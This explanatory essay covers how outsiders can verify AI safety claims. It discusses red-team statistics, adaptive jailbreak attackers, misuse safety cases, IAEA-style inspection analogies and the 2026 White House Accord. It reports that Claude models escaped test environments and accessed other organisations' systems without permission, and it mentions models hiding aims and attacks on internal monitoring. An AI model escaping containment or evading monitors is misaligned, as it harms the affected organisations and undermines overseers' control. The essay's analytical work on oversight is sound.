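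The scoring program could also be wrong. If it misses half of the dangerous replies, 299 apparent failures show only that the true rate is below 2 per cent. The evaluator could measure the program's accuracy beforehand on replies from an unprotected model. It could also ask to keep the transcripts, which would pose little risk to the developer because short replies reveal almost nothing about the weights.

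Trask and colleagues put the enclave's extra computing at under 5 per cent, far less than in the Cambridge prototype, but there is some doubt about the enclave's guarantees. They say that someone could break these only if the company running the computers colluded with the chip's maker. However, some physical attacks on enclaves have needed no help from the maker, and in the pilot Google both ran the computers and owned the model.

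### An attacker who learns from each refusal

The calculation treats every attempt as an independent draw from a fixed set, which is a poor description of a determined attacker. Even if the draws were independent, an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts.

Real attackers also read each refusal and change their next message. They may eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question. An attacker could fail 400 times, find such a method and then get answers to nearly all of the next 100 questions, and an evaluator could not have predicted this from the first 299 failures.

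Static tests have often misled people about safeguards. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes a group of recent defences with almost no successful attacks reported in static tests. Attackers who adapted to them succeeded over 90 per cent of the time. For the same reason, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results only from attackers who know which defence they face.

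Anthropic's filters did much better than that, but they show the same difference. The 4.4 per cent in its 2025 report came from 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, which is a better measure of the filters' strength than the 4.4 per cent.

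*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team, a group paid to break the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them, using any method and in any order. The developer plots the hours each person spends against the number of requests answered. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total.

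The developer then estimates how many people the extra work would deter. Suppose that an attack takes a novice 300 days of work without AI, 220 days with the protected model, including time spent on jailbreaks, and 100 days with an unprotected one. Of 1,000 people who might try, perhaps 20 would persist for 300 days, 40 for 220 days and 100 for 100 days. If everyone who persists succeeds, the protected model adds 20 attackers to the 20 who would have succeeded without AI, while the unprotected one would add 80. The weakest part of this estimate is the number who persist, which comes mostly from expert judgement.

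The conclusion also needs regular renewal. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team keeps working after release and the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market. The developer has to act before the forecast risk crosses the agreed limit, and the example uses one month as a placeholder for the developer's reaction time.

The attackers have to read the model's replies, so they need ordinary remote access rather than an enclave that returns only a count. The developer sees the attacks, which helps here because it has to fix the weaknesses they expose. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes public bounties that bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams, such as those at the American and British government institutes, find subtler attacks. An evaluator can publish the hours spent attacking and the number of requests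 the model answered without publishing a working jailbreak.

### What full access would not cure

If a developer with full access to its own model can't establish something about it either, containment is not the main obstacle. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through their own tests that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies had the weights, the training data and the staff who had built the models.

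| Doubt | Would full access remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| Is the model in use the one that the evaluator tested? | Yes, for as long as the access lasts |
| Did the company leave out bad results? | Mostly, because the evaluator could search for them |
| Did the scoring program misjudge the replies? | Mostly, if experts read the transcripts |
| Does the test measure the real danger? | No |
| Will somebody find a better attack? | No |
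| Is the model hiding an aim? | Only in part, because no current method is reliable enough |

Bengio and colleagues also list information that developers withhold separately from gaps in scientific understanding. They point out that solving the scientific problems would still leave outsiders short of information. Nor would disclosing what developers withhold fill the gaps in the science.

Test results often fail to predict what happens in real use, for three reasons. First, many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to. For instance, a model can find shortcuts to the answers on multiple-choice tests. Second, a model can score well and still have a fault that appears only in use. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores hardly changed.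 Third, testers can't anticipate every failure. For example, some safeguards failed when people put a harmful request in the past tense.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines which gaps in the evidence about rare failures extra tests can close. If n independent attempts all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by n, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million attempts. A computer could run that many inside an enclave without anyone seeing the messages. But the extra attempts don't help if real attackers write different messages from the ones in the collection.

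Limited access also makes it harder to improve weak measurements, because researchers need access to develop better ones. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind contest in which teams looked for an objective that the organisers had hidden in a model, so the organisers could tell which teams were right. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did considerably better than the team that had no access to the data. Outside evaluators would need similar access to find out which of those tools also work on a leading developer's models.

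## Where the comparison with nuclear inspections holds and fails

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much access outsiders get, and people who hope for more often point to the IAEA. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Owners of nuclear secrets accepted inspection once rules and devices limited what inspectors could learn and pass on.
2. AI developers have similar worries about their secrets.
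3. Lawyers and engineers can build similar limits for AI.
4. Inspections of AI developers are therefore feasible too.

The conclusion is only that developers and governments could accept inspections. Inspectors might still learn very little about whether a model is safe.

### Two conditions for optimism

Baker set out a careful version of the argument in 2023. He did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, though he wrote that his views were not necessarily the company's. He imagined a treaty on the training of very large models, under which AI chips would keep a tamper-evident log of their activity and inspectors would check that nobody had moved or altered the chips. He then went through the objections that nuclear negotiators had faced, and counted a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear system had overcome one at least as bad.

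His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres no higher than what states already accept for nuclear plants. The lack of precedent worried him more, but the strongest nuclear systems had also grown out of weak ones. IAEA safeguards first covered only research reactors, and according to an IAEA history, states would then have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". The United States and the Soviet Union checked their first arms treaties by satellite, and later let inspectors count medium-range missiles, then long-range ones.

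His optimism depended on someone developing secure, affordable ways to check chips while protecting private data. It also depended on governments setting up an incomplete system early, with powers they could extend quickly when the political will appeared.

Baker and colleagues worked on the first condition two years later, drawing on 18 expert interviews. They separated declared uses of computing from undeclared ones. Inspectors need to confirm which models ran in the declared uses and how those models scored on the required tests. To rule out undeclared uses, they also need to know that the known data centres were used for nothing else and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

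The study describes six layers of verification that could do this. Three depend on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others, so a cheat would have to defeat them all. If three independent layers each missed a violation 40 per cent of the time, all three would miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. However, some layers may fail together, since a small, loyal team that keeps quiet would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

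Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the equipment until engineers make substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also found workable ways to verify agreements between states, but expected severe political trouble over detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Lawyers and engineers can probably build similar limits, but have not yet built most of them.

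### Twenty-four tools, one by one

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for a counterpart to each in the development of models and in computing. She judged each counterpart by how hard it would be technically, whether it needed cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three of them in detail:

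| IAEA tool | Possible AI counterpart | Feasibility | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A database of open sources, such as news, journal articles and social media | A public database of model releases, company disclosures, patents and chip shipments | High | Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state's agreements require | Extra disclosures by developers, for example on incidents and outside audits | Medium | Developers have to be willing |
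| A complete list of the nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand it |

The ratings depend more on consent than on technology. The easiest tool can be used without anyone's agreement. The hardware list comes last because it requires an authority that doesn't exist, even though data centre operators presumably know what chips they own and a list of chips is technically much simpler than most of the devices in the six layers.

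The IAEA also compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with information from elsewhere, so that a lie in one source may conflict with another. Krawec recommends the same for AI. The benefit depends on sources the developer doesn't control. An evaluator who compares a company's risk report with its internal documents could miss something omitted from both, whereas a public record of chip purchases would be harder for the company to edit.

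### Why owners of secrets let inspectors in

Confidentiality was only one reason states accepted inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. Baker reports that the nuclear-weapon states also volunteered their own commercial plants for safeguards, an apparently critical step that eased other countries' fear of a commercial disadvantage. AI developers might likewise accept inspectors more readily if their competitors had to admit them too.

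A more serious problem with the first premise is that the states with the most dangerous secrets got the mildest inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. A leading AI developer is more like the United States than like Japan or Brazil, because it already has the technology that worries people, and inspectors would be there to examine that technology.

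Treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent, since both sides had weapons and let the other inspect them. Under New START, a 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their technical features. Evidently, rivals with secrets will accept inspectors who count things. Most safety claims about AI, however, concern what is inside the model, and no treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm what is inside a warhead.

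### Counting chips when the weights can be copied

Critics of the nuclear comparison include Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, whose article title called non-proliferation "the wrong framework" for governing AI, and Ian Stewart, who doubted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the IAEA was the best model. Krawec, who cites both pieces, says critics usually point to general differences in the technology, enforceability and the role of states. She thinks they have mostly looked at the IAEA as an organisation instead of at its tools.

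The objection about technology is a good one. Accounts can reveal a theft of plutonium because the store then holds less, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory wouldn't reveal the theft. Safety also has no agreed unit of measurement, and better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given ability, whereas the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium stays useful for decades because the physics of bombs doesn't change. If the computing needed halved every year, a model that once took 10,000 chips to train would take 1,250 after three years, and a rule covering only training runs on at least 10,000 chips would miss it.

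Supporters reply that inspectors should count chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reasons: the most advanced AI needs enormous computing power, and computing on that scale is detectable. The computing used for training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. That much hardware needs large buildings and a lot of electricity.

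Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, goes further and considers chips much easier to monitor than nuclear supply chains. He points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing them, while there are nine nuclear powers. (He is not neutral, since he works for an institute that promotes AI audits and was one of Baker's co-authors in 2025.) The comparison is inexact because it sets suppliers against owners of weapons, but Baker also found the supply of advanced chips far more concentrated than that of uranium. That advantage would shrink if more countries learned to make such chips.

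This reply shows that part of the comparison holds. Inspectors could plausibly inventory chips much as they do uranium, and might establish roughly what the chips were doing. But they could not tell from an inventory whether a model trained on those chips would help somebody make a pathogen. An inventory also leaves the objection about enforceability unanswered. Krawec's low rating for the hardware list tends to support the critics on that point, because there is no body that can compel developers to report.

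### The buildings next door in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in neighbouring buildings. The inspectors did not discover how far the programme had got until Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

Baker collected experts' explanations for this gap in the comprehensive agreements, though he warns that the experts usually cite little evidence. The negotiators apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, and that most countries could not build a complete set of fuel plants. They also knew of no good method for finding hidden plants, and thought governments would never accept inspectors with broad search rights. The first assumption proved wrong when intelligence agencies failed to find Iraq's programme in time. The others were reasonable around 1970 but became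 outdated.

He cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they had promised not to. But he found no known attempt to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq planned in 1990 to take safeguarded reactor fuel for a bomb, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan. The checks on declared plants seem to have worked well enough that governments that wanted to cheat did so elsewhere.

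After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA found that its existing agreements gave it powers it had not been using, such as taking environmental samples and asking for design information earlier. It started to use them almost immediately. The Additional Protocol, which let inspectors into places such as buildings next to the ones they already inspected, took much longer because each state had to agree to it separately, and some still haven't.

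Baker calls the protocol nearly untested against secret fuel plants, because no state is known to have tried to build or run one while it had a protocol in force. The prospect of wider inspections may have deterred cheats, or few states may have wanted to try. Iran is a partial exception, since it followed its protocol for several years and the IAEA found unexplained uranium particles at three sites there.

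### What an undeclared model would be

An outside evaluator usually starts with a model that the developer has chosen to present. The equivalent of Iraq's neighbouring buildings would be a model, or a use of one, that the developer never mentioned:

| What the developer hides | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Traces it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large new model | A secret enrichment plant | Thousands of busy chips for months, and many people who know |
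| A new version of a declared model, retrained to remove its refusals | A declared plant secretly rearranged to enrich further | A few chips busy for hours or days, and another file |
| A declared model in an undeclared job, such as running research with wide permissions | No close equivalent | Internal logs, and what the staff have noticed |

Counting chip-hours would help most with large new models. Retraining a finished model on 64 chips for two days uses about 0.007 per cent of the chip-hours of a training run on 20,000 chips for 90 days, which is too little to show up in the accounts. Baker and colleagues deliberately limited their study to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months.

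However, small changes to a model can matter a great deal. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. He thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but very difficult to tell whether a company has switched off a critical safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

An unreleased model can also affect systems outside the company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The public knows about these cases because the companies reported them.

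An AI version of the Additional Protocol might require a developer to declare every large data centre it uses, every capable model it uses internally and what each model is allowed to do. Evaluators could then ask at short notice to see any of them. METR's team in Anthropic's offices comes closest to this today, but it covers only one company, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

Environmental sampling, the IAEA's best tool for finding secret nuclear work, may have no AI equivalent. It can reveal past work even after the owner has removed the machines, and Baker could think of no obvious counterpart for AI. When a company deletes a model, the remaining evidence is mostly in logs the company controls and in its employees' memories, so whistleblower protection matters more for AI than it has for uranium.

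### Consent and the price of withdrawing it

IAEA inspections also depend on consent, because no state had to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a state gives its consent once, for all its nuclear material and for years ahead, and cannot withdraw it quietly. To leave the treaty, it must give three months' notice and state its reasons, and other states will draw their own conclusions about its motives. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

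An AI developer usually consents to one evaluation at a time. It can decline the next one without breaking any rule, and outsiders can't infer much from the refusal because the developer may be busy or dislike the terms. Under a treaty, by contrast, refusal is evidence. Baker and colleagues note that governments can presume that a state which won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and can make the refusal itself a violation.

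METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its early work on those models was an informal pilot. METR's access has improved greatly since then, but Anthropic can still revoke it, as SE Gyges has objected.

IAEA inspectors work for an organisation that most of the world's governments own and fund, so no single inspected state can shut it down. METR, which evaluates AI developers, is only partly dependent on any one firm. In October 2026 alone, it published a review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment and the results of an attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring. Because METR studies several developers, it would survive losing one, but it would lose the access to that developer that makes its work valuable. Independence is also harder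 to maintain because the people best qualified to do this work can often get jobs at the companies they assess.

METR has published findings unflattering to Anthropic, which is some evidence that depending on the company for access hasn't stopped it from publishing criticism. A right of access would be stronger evidence, because readers can't tell when an evaluator has softened its criticism.

### Findings that nobody enforces

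*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) draws on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of five international security agreements. Its main warning is about what happens after inspectors find a problem. The IAEA can't punish anyone, but it can report a state to the UN Security Council, where the outcome depends on the great powers. The Council's sanctions on Iran led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States later left.

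The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has had the same trouble. It found Syria in violation and suspended its privileges in 2021, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked anything stricter in the Security Council. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the body opened no official investigation.

Wasil still sees value in inspections, because a trusted body can give governments useful information even when they disagree about what to do with it. Brundage draws a similar lesson from Iran, where, he writes, nobody really doubted the IAEA's main conclusions and "bombs are still falling". An IAEA for AI would need access and a reputation for sticking to the facts, but he thinks even both would not resolve a crisis in which one side refuses to follow the rules. He still favours the idea, because most people agree that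 AI should not escape control or make biological weapons easy to build, and shared minimum standards would ease some of the pressure on competitors.

Brundage's own account also suggests that periodic inspections may be too slow for AI. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments would have time to react to a violation. Brundage thinks some specific but important changes in AI could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds. A dozen random visits a year would have only about a 3 per cent chance of catching something that lasts a day. He suggests that AI auditors might watch continuously, but says nobody knows which risks this will work for. If the auditor ran on a model made by the company it was watching, somebody would also have to check the auditor.

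### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

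The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's text does allow that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

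It originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the government's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, and agreed on some. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, announce a plan for its technical controls and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" (the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

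This changes the developers' consent a little. Six companies have now agreed publicly, and in advance, that somebody from outside will check their controls. A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise to the president, which is more awkward than quietly declining an evaluation. Krawec had predicted that the threat of legislation might push developers towards more disclosure, and the accord looks like an example. But each company still chooses its auditor and negotiates the terms:

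| | IAEA inspectors | AI evaluators before the accord | Auditors under the accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for access | A treaty and a safeguards agreement | A contract for each project | A public pledge, and presumably a contract |
| Who chooses them | The IAEA, though the state may object | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Who receives the findings | The state and a Board of 35 governments | The developer, and the public as far as the contract allows | A committee of the company's own board |
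| What follows a refusal | A report to the Board, and possibly to the Security Council | The evaluator may be able to say so | Embarrassment, and perhaps a law later |

People who audit technology companies have asked for rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would gain from a rule limiting the work to accredited firms, but the concern is reasonable. A company with four weeks to hire an auditor can meet the deadline by hiring either one who wants months of access to its internal systems or one who will accept a questionnaire.

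American financial audits had a similar problem. Companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board that sets standards for those firms and inspects their work. No such board exists for AI auditors, who also lack standards as settled as those in accounting.

The accord might still become the kind of early, incomplete system that Baker recommended, like IAEA safeguards when they covered only research reactors. But he wanted such a system to include powers that governments could extend quickly, and the accord gives its auditors no such powers. Even the early IAEA inspectors worked under agreements that a state could not change on its own, whereas a company can replace its auditor the next year if it dislikes the auditor's questions.
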